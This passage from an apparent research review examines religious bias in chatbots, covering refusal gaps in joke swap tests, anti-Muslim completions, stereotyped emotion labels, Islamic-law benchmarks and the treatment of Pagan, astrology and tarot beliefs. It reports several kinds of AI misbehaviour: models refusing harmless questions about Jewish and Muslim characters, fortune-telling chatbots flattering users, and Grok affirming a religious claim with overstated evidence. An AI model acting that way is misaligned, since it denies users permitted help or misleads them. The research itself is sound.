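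Kim and colleagues asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about another, then switched the teller and the target. Averaged over four models, the refusal rate was 73% for a Christian's jokes about Muslims and 60% for a Muslim's jokes about Christians. The largest religious gap was between Jews and atheists. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an atheist's jokes about Jews 31 percentage points more often than a Jew's jokes about atheists. The gap was 25 points for DeepSeek. The gaps for GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok were smaller and could have been due to chance.

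The researchers singled out this pair because its gap was the widest, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. The gap was also modest compared with some outside religion. For example, Claude refused a wealthy person's jokes about the poor 67.5 points more often than the reverse. Kim and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a rule against "punching down", or mocking people with less power. Many human comedians follow a similar rule, and given the history of violence against Jews, some extra caution about jokes at their expense is defensible. The rule works badly when a model applies it to everyone in a group. An atheist in a devout village may have much less power than the neighbors, but a model told only each person's religious label can't take that into account.

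Models were especially reluctant to help anyone insult Muslims, but only about a third of their answers about becoming a Sunni Muslim were positive. Safety training could produce this reluctance without changing how models answer questions about conversion. A developer who tested only for slurs might therefore conclude that a model treated Muslims well and miss how it advised users who wanted to become Muslim.

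Swap tests can also cover subjects with no obvious connection to religion. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (Khan, Umer and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on advice about buying stocks, a house or life insurance. The adviser and the client were each Christian, Muslim, Hindu or non-religious, which gave 16 pairings and 432 answers in total. Depending on the model and the decision, only 12% to 18% of the advice was free of religious framing. When adviser and client shared a faith, the models almost always mentioned it. They also often appealed to the adviser's religion when the client was non-religious, which is harder to excuse because nothing suggested that the client shared that religion.

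The 12% to 18% figure is less serious than it sounds. In 15 of the 16 pairings, the prompt named at least one religion, so a model could reasonably treat religion as relevant. The study measured the language of the advice, not its substance, so it can't show whether Hindus received worse investment tips than Christians. Identical advice would not always be best, either. A Muslim buying a house may want to know about financing that avoids interest, which many Muslims believe their religion forbids, but most Christian buyers would have little use for that information.

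## Stereotypes, over-attribution and factual errors

Stereotypes, over-attribution and factual errors have little to do with which faith a chatbot prefers. Suppose a Hindu user wants help with a cover letter for an accounting job and mentions that she keeps her temple's books. A chatbot that describes her as gentle and spiritual has used a stereotype, which ties a group to a trait. If it presents bookkeeping as part of her dharma, or religious duty, that is over-attribution, because it lets her religion shape an answer to which her religion is irrelevant. If it tells her that Hinduism forbids everyone to eat meat, it has made a factual error, since many Hindus eat meat and the tradition has no single rule.

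A swap test would probably reveal the stereotype, but it could miss the other two faults if the model made them with every faith.

### Muslims and violence

The best-known religious stereotype in a language model comes from GPT-3, which had no post-training. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained any of 26 words, phrases or fragments, such as "bomb", "kill" and "shot", and 66 of the 100 did. Israelsen and colleagues put the rate for other religious groups at 5% to 15%.

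The count is crude. "Ax" is also part of "tax" and "relax", and in one published example the two Muslims order "two shots of vodka", which contains a keyword. The method also doesn't separate Muslims who commit violence from Muslims who suffer it. But accidental matches should be about as common for Christians, so they can't explain a gap of 50 points. A different test had a similar result. GPT-3 completed the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. It completed the analogy for Jews with "money", another old stereotype, 5% of the time.

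Abid and colleagues weakened the association between Muslims and violence by starting the prompt with a compliment, such as "Muslims are hard-working." The share of violent completions fell to 46% across 50 adjectives, and to 20% with the best six. The compliments worked mostly by moving the text to another topic. "Luxurious" produced stories about expensive restaurants, while "calm" made little difference.

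OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings, partly to reduce toxic output, and called the result InstructGPT. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the test with 1,200 continuations. They read the flagged stories to check whether they blamed the people in the prompt for a crime. Few did, and the bias against Muslims was weak. They then replaced the religious labels with made-up full names typical of each religion. The rate of violence rose several-fold and was highest for Muslim names. Retraining had apparently reduced the bias when a prompt used the word "Muslim", but not when it implied the religion through a name.

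ChatGPT, the next model tested, was many times more biased than InstructGPT when the prompt used the word itself, though less biased than GPT-3. The study's abstract says the same was true for names, but its results section reports similar rates for names in ChatGPT and InstructGPT.

There is little evidence about newer models. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (2025), a review of attempts to reduce the bias with better prompts, found that half of the studies used GPT-3.5. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) has a sensible design, which changes one word of identity in a loan application, a job application or a refugee's claim and compares the decisions. But its rates for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and other models are not evidence, because the caption of the results table calls the numbers "illustrative placeholders", and the effect attributed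 to step-by-step reasoning differs between the abstract and the results.

The 66% figure describes a model that hardly anyone uses now, so it would be wrong to apply it to current chatbots. The refusal tests described earlier, in which models protected Muslims and Jews more than other groups, suggest that developers have worked to reduce open hostility, but they don't show whether the association with names has gone.

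### Emotions, refusals and caste

Stereotypes can also be flattering. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told seven models to play a person of a given religion and name the main emotion that person would feel in a given situation. The 7,586 situations came from an older survey in which people described events from their own lives, such as a grandmother's death or a betrayal by friends. The characters were Jewish, Catholic, Protestant, Muslim, Buddhist, Hindu or not religious. Each religious character had a devout, a practicing and a cultural version. The researchers worded the instruction three ways and collected about three million answers.

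All seven models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, regardless of how observant the Buddhists were. A small version of Llama 3 often attributed "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining, to Jews and "khushu", humility before God, to Muslims. For Hindus, Llama 2 models often produced "ahimsa", the principle of nonviolence, which isn't an emotion. Llama 3 models tended to produce "krodha", or wrath. Two generations of models from one company attributed nearly opposite traits to Hindus, which suggests that they were attaching Sanskrit words to the label "Hindu" rather than drawing on Hindu teaching. People with no religion were described as frustrated, disappointed and regretful. GPT-4o's answers differed only slightly between religions, except for Buddhists.

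The study's design encourages stereotypes, because a model told to play a "devout Buddhist" and answer with one emotion has little other information to use. The study also doesn't compare the models' answers with how real Buddhists or Jews react to the same events, so it can't show how much the models exaggerate. Some differences between the answers may be accurate, since religions do encourage particular emotions. The criticism of "kvetch" is easier to defend, because no branch of Judaism teaches its followers to complain when a friend betrays them.

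Some models declined to answer at all, and they did so much more often for some religions than for others.

| Model | Jewish characters | Muslim characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 55.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

Llama 2 refused to answer for 8.5% of Protestants, 7.8% of Hindus and 6.2% of Catholics, and almost never for people without a religion. The questions were harmless, so the words "Jew" and "Muslim" were themselves triggering refusals, probably as a side effect of safety training meant to protect both groups. The problem had nearly disappeared from the larger Llama 3 model by 2024, so a general claim that chatbots refuse to discuss Jews and Muslims would be out of date.

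Another kind of stereotype treats the largest group as if it were everyone. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth and colleagues, 2025) examined how models represent religion and caste, the hereditary ranking of groups in South Asia, in stories about life events in India. According to Khan and colleagues, it found that the models overrepresented Hinduism. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so a representative set of a hundred wedding stories would include about eighty Hindu weddings, whereas a model that always picked the most likely kind of wedding would write a hundred.

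An answer about Hinduism can leave out lower-caste Hindus, a problem that counting the religions covered would not reveal. A user who asks how Hindu families mark a boy's coming of age may read about the sacred thread ceremony. That rite traditionally belongs to the upper castes, so an answer that doesn't say so presents their custom as one all Hindus share. A Dalit user, from the groups at the bottom of the caste order, would not find their own family's customs in the answer.

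### Religion where it has no bearing

Research on over-attribution has grown out of work on chatbots with memory, and most of it isn't about religion. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model inserts a user's stored details into answers that don't need them. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found this behavior in recent Claude and Gemini models. Sometimes the model only adds a detail to an otherwise standard answer, such as mentioning the user's job when defining a term. In worse cases, it turns a request for information into personal advice.

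*PersEvalBench* (2026) describes further errors that easily apply to religion. A model may assert a preference that the user never stated, for instance by assuming that a Jewish user keeps kosher. It may also treat a mild preference as the main criterion. The benchmark's example is a user who urgently needs a dermatologist and prefers female practitioners "if possible". A religious equivalent would be to offer only Catholic hospitals to a Catholic with chest pains.

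The financial advice study from the previous section comes closest to a direct test with religion. Its prompts asked for a short email from an adviser to a client, and three researchers ran each prompt in the chatbots' free versions in mid-2025. The study calls some of its clients "non-religious", but the prompts say only "a financial client". When the prompt gave the adviser's religion but not the client's, the emails mostly appealed to the adviser's faith in 21 of 27 combinations of religion, product and model. They were written as if a Muslim adviser's client were also Muslim, or would at least welcome the religious language.

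About 87% to 93% of each model's emails had religious framing when the prompt named a religion, and none did when it didn't. These rates are high, but the prompts were one sentence long and religion was almost the only detail in them. A better test would put the user's religion in a stored profile or an earlier conversation and then ask about index funds.

The researchers also counted every religious reference as bias, even one that could help the client. The differences in tone are harder to justify. Khan and colleagues found that emails to Hindu and Muslim clients were more deferential ("you may wish to consider"), while emails to Christians and clients of unstated religion more often used "you should". They judged tone by reading the emails with ChatGPT's help, not by using a fixed scale.

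Sometimes a religion is relevant to only part of a task. The sociologist Joshua Tom and his co-authors had language models write sermons for clergy of various races and religious traditions. According to CSDE's *Tom Publishes Article on Religion and Racial Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from a University of Washington research center, the sermons for evangelical Protestant pastors were easier to read than those for rabbis and imams. A rabbi's sermon should differ from a pastor's in its texts and themes, but it doesn't need to be harder to read. The models may have absorbed a stereotype of learned rabbis and plain-spoken evangelicals, or they may have imitated a real difference. Only a comparison with actual sermons could settle this. Readability formulas also tend to rate long words as difficult, so a few transliterated Hebrew or Arabic terms can make a simple text look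 harder than it is.

### How a cure for omission can overshoot

Suppose a developer reads that chatbots leave religion out of everyday advice and adds a standing instruction to remember the user's faith and bring it in wherever it might help. A user called Samira then mentions that she is Muslim when she asks how to train for a half marathon during Ramadan. The chatbot makes good use of her religion by suggesting that she run shortly before sunset, so that she can drink soon afterward.

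A month later Samira writes that her mother has died and she can't sleep. The chatbot recommends regular hours and less coffee, and adds that she might find comfort in prayers for the dead or in talking to an imam. Critics who object when chatbots leave out religion have asked for this kind of answer. She then asks why her spreadsheet shows an error. The chatbot finds the missing bracket and adds that patience is a virtue in Islam. When she asks which of two laptops to buy, with battery life in mind, it picks the cheaper one, saying that her faith discourages extravagance.

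The remark about patience is only irritating, but the laptop advice is worse because religion changed the recommendation. A benchmark that rewards any mention of religion would score both as improvements. Axios noted that adding more religion could feel like proselytizing. Samira could also reasonably wonder what else the chatbot infers from the word "Muslim".

Even a low error rate produces many irrelevant mentions of religion, because most questions have nothing to do with faith. Suppose religion is relevant to 50 of a user's next 1,000 questions. A chatbot that brings it up in 80% of those and in 10% of the others will do so 40 times when it is relevant and 95 times when it isn't. Any test for omission therefore also needs questions whose answers should not mention religion. *OP-Bench* includes such questions for personal details in general.

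Some tests of personalization can instead reward assumptions based on a user's religion. *LUCid* (2026) has an LLM judge decide whether an answer fits the "likely norms, values, and sensitivities" of a person of the user's religion. The judge ignores whether the answer mentions the religion, so superficial references to it earn no credit. But a Muslim who drinks wine or a Catholic who uses contraception differs from the likely norms, and a model trained to satisfy this judge would learn to give them advice that fits those norms rather than their own beliefs and habits.

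### How accurate chatbots are about Islam

ChatGPT's users ask about Islam more than any other religion, and researchers have built several large tests of how accurately models answer questions about it. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on the Quran, the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and fiqh (Islamic law). Of the 26 models tested in early 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, averaging 93.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

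| Model | Quran | Hadith | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.3% | 93.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.6% | 90.8% | 72.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.1% | 65.6% | 74.0% |
| Jais 2 (built for Arabic) | 48.1% | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.4% | 41.6% | 45.2% |

Training a model mainly for Arabic evidently doesn't make it an expert on Islam. The high scores on the Quran also don't show that a model can give a believer good advice, because the questions are about which chapter a verse comes from or how many verses a chapter has.

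Models do much worse when they have to write the answer themselves. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 tasks drawn from 38 legal texts. The best model answered correctly 67.65% of the time and invented material in 21.25% of cases, while several got under 35% right. The models did worst on tasks that required exact knowledge, such as listing the conditions of a valid contract, and better on apparently harder ones, such as finding the reason behind a rule. The researchers think fluent general reasoning masks missing knowledge on the harder tasks. An LLM judge scored the answers and may also have overrated long, plausible arguments.

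Six of the nine models accepted a false premise in more than 40% of the questions that contained one, and the worst did so in 86%. This matters because ordinary users often ask about rules they half remember. If someone asks why Islam bans a type of contract that it doesn't ban, a model that accepts the premise would explain the supposed ban.

A model can also decline to answer, and *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) gave models credit for doing so when they lacked the answer. According to Elmahjub and colleagues' summary of the results, GPT-4o answered 46% of questions about worship correctly in English and 28% in Arabic, and it seldom abstained. Gemini abstained 90% of the time and gave wrong answers 1% of the time. Neither model is much use to someone with a practical question, such as whether a missed prayer can be made up. Abdelaal and colleagues also point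 out that a language model generated the test's reference answers, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct.

### One school presented as the whole

Sunni Islam has four main schools of law, which accept one another as valid. They agree on much but differ on, for example, whether men must say the five daily prayers in a group. In the Hanbali school, group prayer is each man's duty, in the Shafi'i school it is a duty of the community as a whole, and in the Maliki school it is only recommended. A chatbot that writes "Islam recommends praying in a group" presents the Maliki position as that of Islam in general.

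*IslamicMMLU* includes 800 questions that each offer one correct answer from each of the four Sunni schools of law, with no hint about which to choose. An impartial model would pick each school about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash nearly did. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, while models built for Arabic leaned toward the Hanafi school. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that training text from the Gulf explains the Hanafi lean, but that school is strongest in Turkey and in Central and South Asia, not in the Gulf.

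They also report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference passed a strict test of statistical significance. This can't be right if the test included all 800 answers, because GPT-5.1's preference would also have passed easily (its chi-squared value would be about 48 or more, against 16 for Claude). The safest conclusion is that models differ in which school they favor. Specialized chatbots can also favor one school. *Ansari* (2026) reports that the Islamic chatbot Ansari topped the benchmark's public ranking with 94.2% and leaned toward the Shafi'i school.

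The differences between Sunni and Shia Islam are larger. Suppose a man dies leaving a daughter and a brother, with no other close relatives, debts or will. Under Sunni law, the daughter and the brother each receive half of the estate. Under the law of the Twelvers, the largest Shia branch, the daughter receives everything, because a child excludes the dead man's siblings. A chatbot that tells a Twelver woman in this position that "Islamic law" gives her half is correctly stating the Sunni rule but misinforming her about her own tradition, and she would lose half of her inheritance if she acted on the answer.

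By Brown's figures, Shia Muslims make up roughly 10% to 15% of all Muslims, so a model that always answered from Sunni sources would suit most Muslim users and score well on most tests. It would lose no marks for this on *IslamicMMLU*, which uses only Sunni hadith collections and schools of law. Abdelaal and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add Shia law, but for now the benchmark has the same fault it is meant to measure in chatbots, because it treats Sunni Islam as the whole of Islam. *IslamicLegalBench* covers three Shia schools as well as the four Sunni ones.

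Chatbots can also err by blending Sunni and Shia rulings, or those of different Sunni schools, without telling the user. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "sectarian drift". The result may be a set of instructions that no scholar of any school would endorse, even though each sentence has a respectable source. The paper recommends that chatbots label the school behind a ruling and show where authorities disagree.

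Chatbots can make similar mistakes about other religions. Whether Jews may eat rice at Passover, for example, depends on the community. Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in central and eastern Europe, have traditionally avoided it, while many Sephardic Jews, with roots in Spain and Portugal, eat it. A chatbot can explain this in two sentences or ask which custom the user's family follows. Doing so for every question would be tedious and often unnecessary, since the branches of a religion agree on much of daily practice. But a chatbot has to identify the questions on which they disagree, and a test that accepts only one answer per question can't measure whether it does.

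## Esoteric, Pagan and folk beliefs and disputed claims of fact

A chatbot's answers about Wicca are much harder to check than its answers about Shia inheritance law, which a researcher can look up. Wicca is the best-known modern Pagan religion, and its followers usually practice witchcraft as part of their worship. Some covens keep their rites secret. Wicca also has no central authority or agreed scripture, so two Wiccans can answer the same question differently without either being wrong.

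Astrology has many written sources, but they contradict each other. Most Western astrologers measure the zodiac from the spring equinox, while most Indian astrologers measure it against the stars. The two zodiacs are now about 24 degrees apart, so a person born on March 25 is an Aries in the first and a Pisces in the second. A chatbot that gives an Indian user the Western sign without saying so makes the same kind of mistake as one that gives a Shia user the Sunni rule.

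Many Indigenous communities pass on their traditions by word of mouth, and missionaries and anthropologists wrote much of what is in print about these traditions. Some ceremonies are open only to initiates, so a community may prefer that a chatbot say little about them. An answer that leaves out details is then respectful, but a benchmark that rewards every mention of religion would score it lower.

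Pagan writers have worried about the quality of AI writing on their traditions. In The Wild Hunt's *AI biases, "hallucinations" and the larger implications*, Michelle Belanger predicted that an AI-written Pagan book would offer a "Christianized European take", and warned that errors in herbal remedies and incense blends could poison someone. Ivo Dominguez Jr. feared that a glut of poor beginner books would mislead newcomers. These were predictions, and both writers' own books would compete with the AI-written ones. If developers train later models on such books, the errors could also appear in chatbots' answers.

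### Missing from the categories

None of the 14 traditions in the conversion study is Pagan, Indigenous or esoteric. Israelsen and colleagues wanted to include less represented groups and chose the Bahá'í Faith, the Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses. All three have a central governing body and official publications, which most Pagans and astrologers lack. Each new tradition adds work because it must be paired with every other in both directions, but a fifteenth would have added only 28 questions, or 560 answers across the 20 models, to a total of 3,640 answers.

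The AllFaith benchmark has a similar gap, since none of its contributed questions came from a Pagan, Indigenous or esoteric group. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) give the LLM judge God, commandments, prayer, holy texts, pastors, bishops and imams as examples of religion. If a chatbot suggested that a grieving user set out food for an ancestor, the judge would have to decide whether that resembled any of these examples. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used the categories Buddhist, Christian, Hindu, Jewish, Muslim and unaffiliated, so it has no obvious category for a Wiccan.

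OpenAI's report on religious requests gave no Pagan figure either. Tejeda y Moreno, writing in The Wild Hunt in November 2026, asked how the company recognizes and counts requests about Pagan practices. A request for a full-moon ritual could count as religion, and one for a tarot reading could count as religion or entertainment. Tejeda y Moreno has a stake in the answer because, according to The Wild Hunt's *Study Reports AI-Generated Books Flood Witchcraft and Religious Publishing*, he is national first officer of the Covenant of the Goddess, an organization of Witches and Pagans that has published its own concerns about AI in spiritual practice.

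These categories come from outside AI research. The Wild Hunt's *New Becket Index Finds Rising Support for Religious Freedom* (2026) notes that an American index of religious freedom doesn't explicitly mention Pagans, Wiccans or Heathens, who worship the Norse gods. The Wild Hunt's *Government “Anti-Christian Bias” Task Force Report Frames Religious Freedom* (2026) adds that local authorities deciding on land use often rely on narrow definitions of religion, which can disadvantage traditions without institutions.

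Counts of religious affiliation also miss folk beliefs. A Mexican Catholic who visits a folk healer counts as a Catholic, and many Chinese people who burn incense for their ancestors say they have no religion when surveyed. The number of people who identify with a tradition can therefore be a poor guide to how many will ask a chatbot about it. *Interpretive Cultures* (2026), a study of AI-assisted tarot, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center report that 30% of Americans consult astrology, tarot cards or fortune tellers. That figure includes people who read horoscopes for fun, but it is far above the share who belong to any Pagan religion.

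### What researchers have tested

Few studies have directly tested how chatbots answer questions about astrology, tarot, witchcraft or folk religion. No published swap test appears to compare any of them with a major religion. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of other topics.

Some papers show how researchers themselves classify these beliefs. *Can a Hallucinating Model help in Reducing Human "Hallucination"?* (2024) groups astrology and telepathy with conspiracy theories as "unwarranted beliefs" and proposes using language models to argue people out of them. It defines these as beliefs that people hold firmly despite a lack of empirical support. This definition would also cover much religious doctrine, but the examples in the paper's introduction are all less socially accepted beliefs.

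*Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a prompt asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to combine tarot with the periodic table. Gemini supplied a system of correspondences and added that the result would be symbolic, not a scientifically verifiable way to predict anything, though the published passage contains no request for a disclaimer. OpenAI's o3 then rated the answer 2 out of 10 for hallucination, largely because Gemini had labeled its speculation. o3 also objected that no established tradition links the noble gases to the Temperance card, so it evidently treated a faithful account of tarot differently from an invented one. This single unusual request can't show how models respond to ordinary users who want their cards read.

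Research on chatbot divination in China focuses mainly on the users. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) found that people consulted chatbots about resigning from a job or continuing their studies, and for comfort before exams or after quarrels. One participant habitually consulted them before making decisions. In the study's trials, 17 users found that the model often fitted its answers to their tone and expectations. It complimented them, or mentioned setbacks and then said that things would improve. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users check a reading by repeating it or asking another model. Neither method can show whether the prediction is true, though both may show how easily it changes.

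### Describing, speaking from within and endorsing

A chatbot can do three different things with a belief, and people who complain about its answers often confuse them.

Describing a belief means reporting that some people hold it. For example, the description "Astrologers associate Saturn with delay" is accurate if astrologers make that association.

A chatbot speaks from within a belief when it answers by a tradition's own rules at the user's request. For example, it might tell a user who wants a chart reading, "Saturn in your seventh house suggests a late marriage." This answer is accurate as astrology if a competent astrologer would recognize it.

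A chatbot endorses a belief when it asserts that the belief is true or gives advice that makes sense only if it is. The same sentence about Saturn becomes an endorsement when the user wanted dating advice and never mentioned astrology. A reply is also an endorsement if it stays in character after the user asks, "But is this really true?" Endorsements have to be judged by evidence about the world.

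*Truth Forest* (2023) gives an example of what happens when a test ignores these distinctions. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 2 to make its answers more truthful, and tested the method on a set of questions that included 22 about superstitions. When asked why people shouldn't mention *Macbeth* in a theater, the original model replied that doing so is generally considered bad luck. The test counted this as wrong but accepted the adjusted model's reply, that *Macbeth* is a play and there is "no reason not to mention it in a theater". Yet the first answer correctly described what actors believe, and it would have been more useful to someone starting work backstage.

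The test also rejected the statement that Libras "are known for being social, charming, and diplomatic". This statement is harder to classify because it could be a report of what astrologers think or a claim about people born in October. Adding "in astrology" would have made it clear that the first reading was meant.

Some critics will say that speaking from within a belief amounts to endorsing it, because users forget that they asked for a performance. The Chinese study gives some support to this objection, since people who ask a fortune-teller about resigning may then resign. But refusing to speak from within any belief would also stop a chatbot from writing a sermon or explaining to a Catholic what to say in confession. A better response is to watch for decisions about money, health or work that depend on the reading.

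### The age of the universe

One of the AllFaith questions is "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old and listed the measurements behind the figure. Wingate and colleagues present this as an example of omission, because the answer doesn't mention creation narratives, young-earth creationism or the dialogue between cosmology and theology. Survey participants expected an answer to mention religion 65% of the time, but none of the models mentioned it.

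The 65% is less persuasive than it looks because the survey told participants that they were about to read "ethical, moral or religious questions", so a participant who found a question about cosmology among them would suspect that it had something to do with religion. The question is also an odd one for this benchmark, since it would probably have failed the filter applied to questions from chatbot logs, which rejected those that were mainly factual or scientific.

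A chatbot asked how old the universe is could give the scientific figure and truthfully add that some Christians, reading Genesis literally, believe the universe is only several thousand years old. That would help a parent whose child has heard both numbers, but most people who type this question want one number. Many believers also accept the scientific figure, and Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory.

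Answering from within the belief would suit a user who asked how to teach Genesis at a young-earth Sunday school. Endorsing young-earth creationism would be an error, and so would a compromise such as "estimates range from 6,000 to 13.8 billion years", which treats a doctrine and a measurement as comparable estimates. Counting a plain factual answer as an omission therefore gives developers a poor incentive, because a model could improve its score by making the answer vaguer.

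### A birth chart and a paid curse

If a user gives the time and place of her birth and asks what her chart means for her career, a chatbot can answer in astrology's terms because she has asked for astrology. It should say which zodiac it is using and calculate the positions properly, since a wrong chart is a mistake by astrology's own standards. Astrologers also recognize difficult periods, so a chatbot that turns every one into a promise of success flatters the user and misrepresents the practice. If she then asks whether to resign because of Saturn, the chatbot should set astrology aside and discuss her savings and her prospects.

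Another user says that an online healer has found a curse on his family and will lift it for $900. A chatbot can warn him without ruling on the supernatural, because an unrequested diagnosis, urgency and a large fee are a familiar pattern of fraud. Many practitioners give the same warning. Saying only that curses aren't real may be accurate, but a frightened man who believes in them may ignore that answer and pay. Endorsing the curse would help the healer take his money. The chatbot could also ask about his own tradition, which may have a free prayer or cleansing rite. If his fear points to a delusion, he needs a different kind of help.

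The same warning should apply to a preacher who promises healing for a $900 donation. A model that described the curse as fraud but the donation as generous would be basing its answer on the seller's status.

Suppose instead that he asks the chatbot to lift the curse. Li and colleagues report that professional diviners in China believe language models lack the "spiritual power" that real divination requires. The diviners have an income to protect, as the researchers note, but the belief is also part of their tradition. A chatbot speaking faithfully from within such a tradition would therefore tell him that it can't perform the rite, just as it should tell a Catholic that it can't grant absolution.

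### Grok and the false gods

On October 1, 2026, an X user asked Grok to remove the false gods from a picture. According to The Catholic Herald's *Grok AI affirms the divinity of Christ* (2026), the picture showed Jesus among Egyptian and Aztec deities, the founders of other world religions, Satan, a video-game character and Thor as he appears in Marvel's films. Grok returned an image of Jesus alone. The Christian Post's *Sam Altman warns against AI gaining religious authority* (2026) reports that Grok then cited the Bible and "historical evidence for the empty tomb", and wrote, "I affirm that Jesus is the Son of God". The original post was later deleted.

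Grok could not carry out the request neutrally, because identifying false gods requires a view about which gods, if any, are true. An atheist might have expected an empty picture. Grok could have asked whose view to use, or said that it was following Christian teaching, and the edited image would then have been an answer from within that view. The phrase "I affirm", however, is an endorsement.

Grok also presented its endorsement as a historical finding. Historians widely agree that Jesus existed, but they disagree about the empty tomb, and historical methods can't establish that God raised anyone from the dead. Grok also exaggerated in claiming "strong contemporary attestation", since the earliest surviving Christian texts date from roughly twenty years after the crucifixion. Christians can believe in the resurrection without accepting Grok's account of the evidence for it.

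The picture illustrates how a small tradition gets classed as entertainment. Thor appeared as a superhero, and press coverage described the ancient gods as mythological, although Heathens worship Thor today and some Pagans worship Egyptian gods. A Heathen could reasonably feel as insulted by the edit as a Christian would by an edit that left only Thor. One widely shared exchange can't show how often Grok answers this way, but it is consistent with the conversion study, in which Grok 4.20 was the most uneven of the 20 models.

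Two days later, Sam Altman wrote on X that he was very uncomfortable with attempts to give AI models "religious force" or to surrender human judgment to them, and he called this a safety issue. It is doubtful that he was replying to Grok, though some accounts treat the post that way. The Christian Post calls the message unprompted and says that Altman didn't explain what he was responding to. Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, doesn't mention Grok and interprets the post as a criticism of Anthropic, one of whose founders had been meeting religious leaders to discuss whether its models might be conscious.

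Altman objects to how people treat a chatbot, which is a separate matter from what the chatbot asserts. Grok's endorsement encourages people to treat Grok as an authority. But the Chinese participant who consulted a chatbot before making decisions also gave it considerable authority, without needing it to profess any faith.

### Tarot and prayers for healing

A swap test could show whether chatbots hold small traditions to a stricter standard. Researchers would ask a model many times for tarot readings and for prayers for healing, then compare how often it adds that science doesn't support the practice. They would have to count practical advice, such as "keep taking your medication", separately.

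There is a serious case that accuracy requires the disclaimer for tarot. A tarot reading makes claims about the user's life for which the model has no evidence, whereas a prayer is addressed to God and usually predicts nothing, so it may contain no claim to correct. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can undermine users' judgment, counts it as a harm when a model validates questionable beliefs without an adequate caveat. Its examples concern 5G towers, antidepressants and election fraud, but the reasoning extends easily to a user who takes a tarot reading as an instruction to sell her house.

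This argument justifies treating predictions differently from petitions, but it doesn't justify treating tarot differently from religion. "Will praying heal my mother?" asks for a prediction, and researchers have tested that too. In a trial that Herbert Benson's team published in 2006, 52% of heart-bypass patients had complications when strangers prayed for them and 51% did when the strangers did not. Neither group knew whether it was being prayed for. In a 1985 test by the physicist Shawn Carlson, astrologers matched birth charts to personality profiles about as often as they would have by guessing. Many believers reply that God can't be put to the test, and many tarot readers say that the cards are for reflection and don't predict anything. If those replies excuse one practice from a disclaimer, they should excuse the other. The case for a disclaimer is stronger for prayer if we consider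 the stakes, because a patient who relies on prayer instead of treatment risks more than someone who consults the cards about a date.

Another possible explanation for the difference is the traditions' social status. Writers often label horoscopes as entertainment but rarely do that to prayers, so a model could learn the same pattern from its training text. Developers also have more reason to fear offending a billion Catholics than a scattered community of tarot readers. To separate the effect of status from that of accuracy, researchers could compare answers to requests involving the same kind of claim from traditions of different status.

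| Type of request | Established religion | Small or uninstitutional tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Choose a lucky wedding date by Hindu astrology | Choose a lucky wedding date with tarot cards |
| Prayer for healing | Ask Saint Brigid to heal my mother | Ask the goddess Brigid to heal my mother |

Accuracy could explain why a chatbot treats one row differently from another, but it gives little reason to treat entries in the same row differently. The two prayers are an especially close match, since Brigid is both an Irish saint and a goddess whom many Pagans honor. A model that wrote the Catholic prayer without comment but told the Pagan that no scientific evidence supports the goddess's existence would be responding to the status of the two religions.

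Developers could close such a gap by adding a disclaimer to every prayer or to none. Adding one to every prayer would tell most users something they hadn't asked about, at a bad moment. Without disclaimers, the chatbot would write both prayers as requested and give the evidence to anyone who asks whether prayer works.

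## Whether a secular default is neutral

Evidence can settle how old the universe is, but it can't settle whether someone who feels guilty should see a priest, a therapist or neither. On questions like that, leaving religion out can look like the neutral choice because it takes no side between Catholics, Muslims and atheists. Critics reply that it takes the side of people who live without religion. Their argument has four premises:

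1. Advice on how to live must draw on some resources and leave out others.
2. Regularly leaving out one family of resources favors its rivals.
3. Users take a chatbot's answer as impartial.
4. A system that advises very many people owes them impartiality.

The conclusion is that a secular default wrongs religious users.

### Intention, justification and effect

Political philosophers have argued for decades over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and they distinguish several kinds of neutrality. A chatbot's default is neutral in intention if the developer isn't trying to promote or discourage any tradition. It is neutral in justification if the developer's reasons for it don't assume that any tradition is true or better than another. It is neutral in effect if it leaves no tradition stronger or weaker relative to its rivals.

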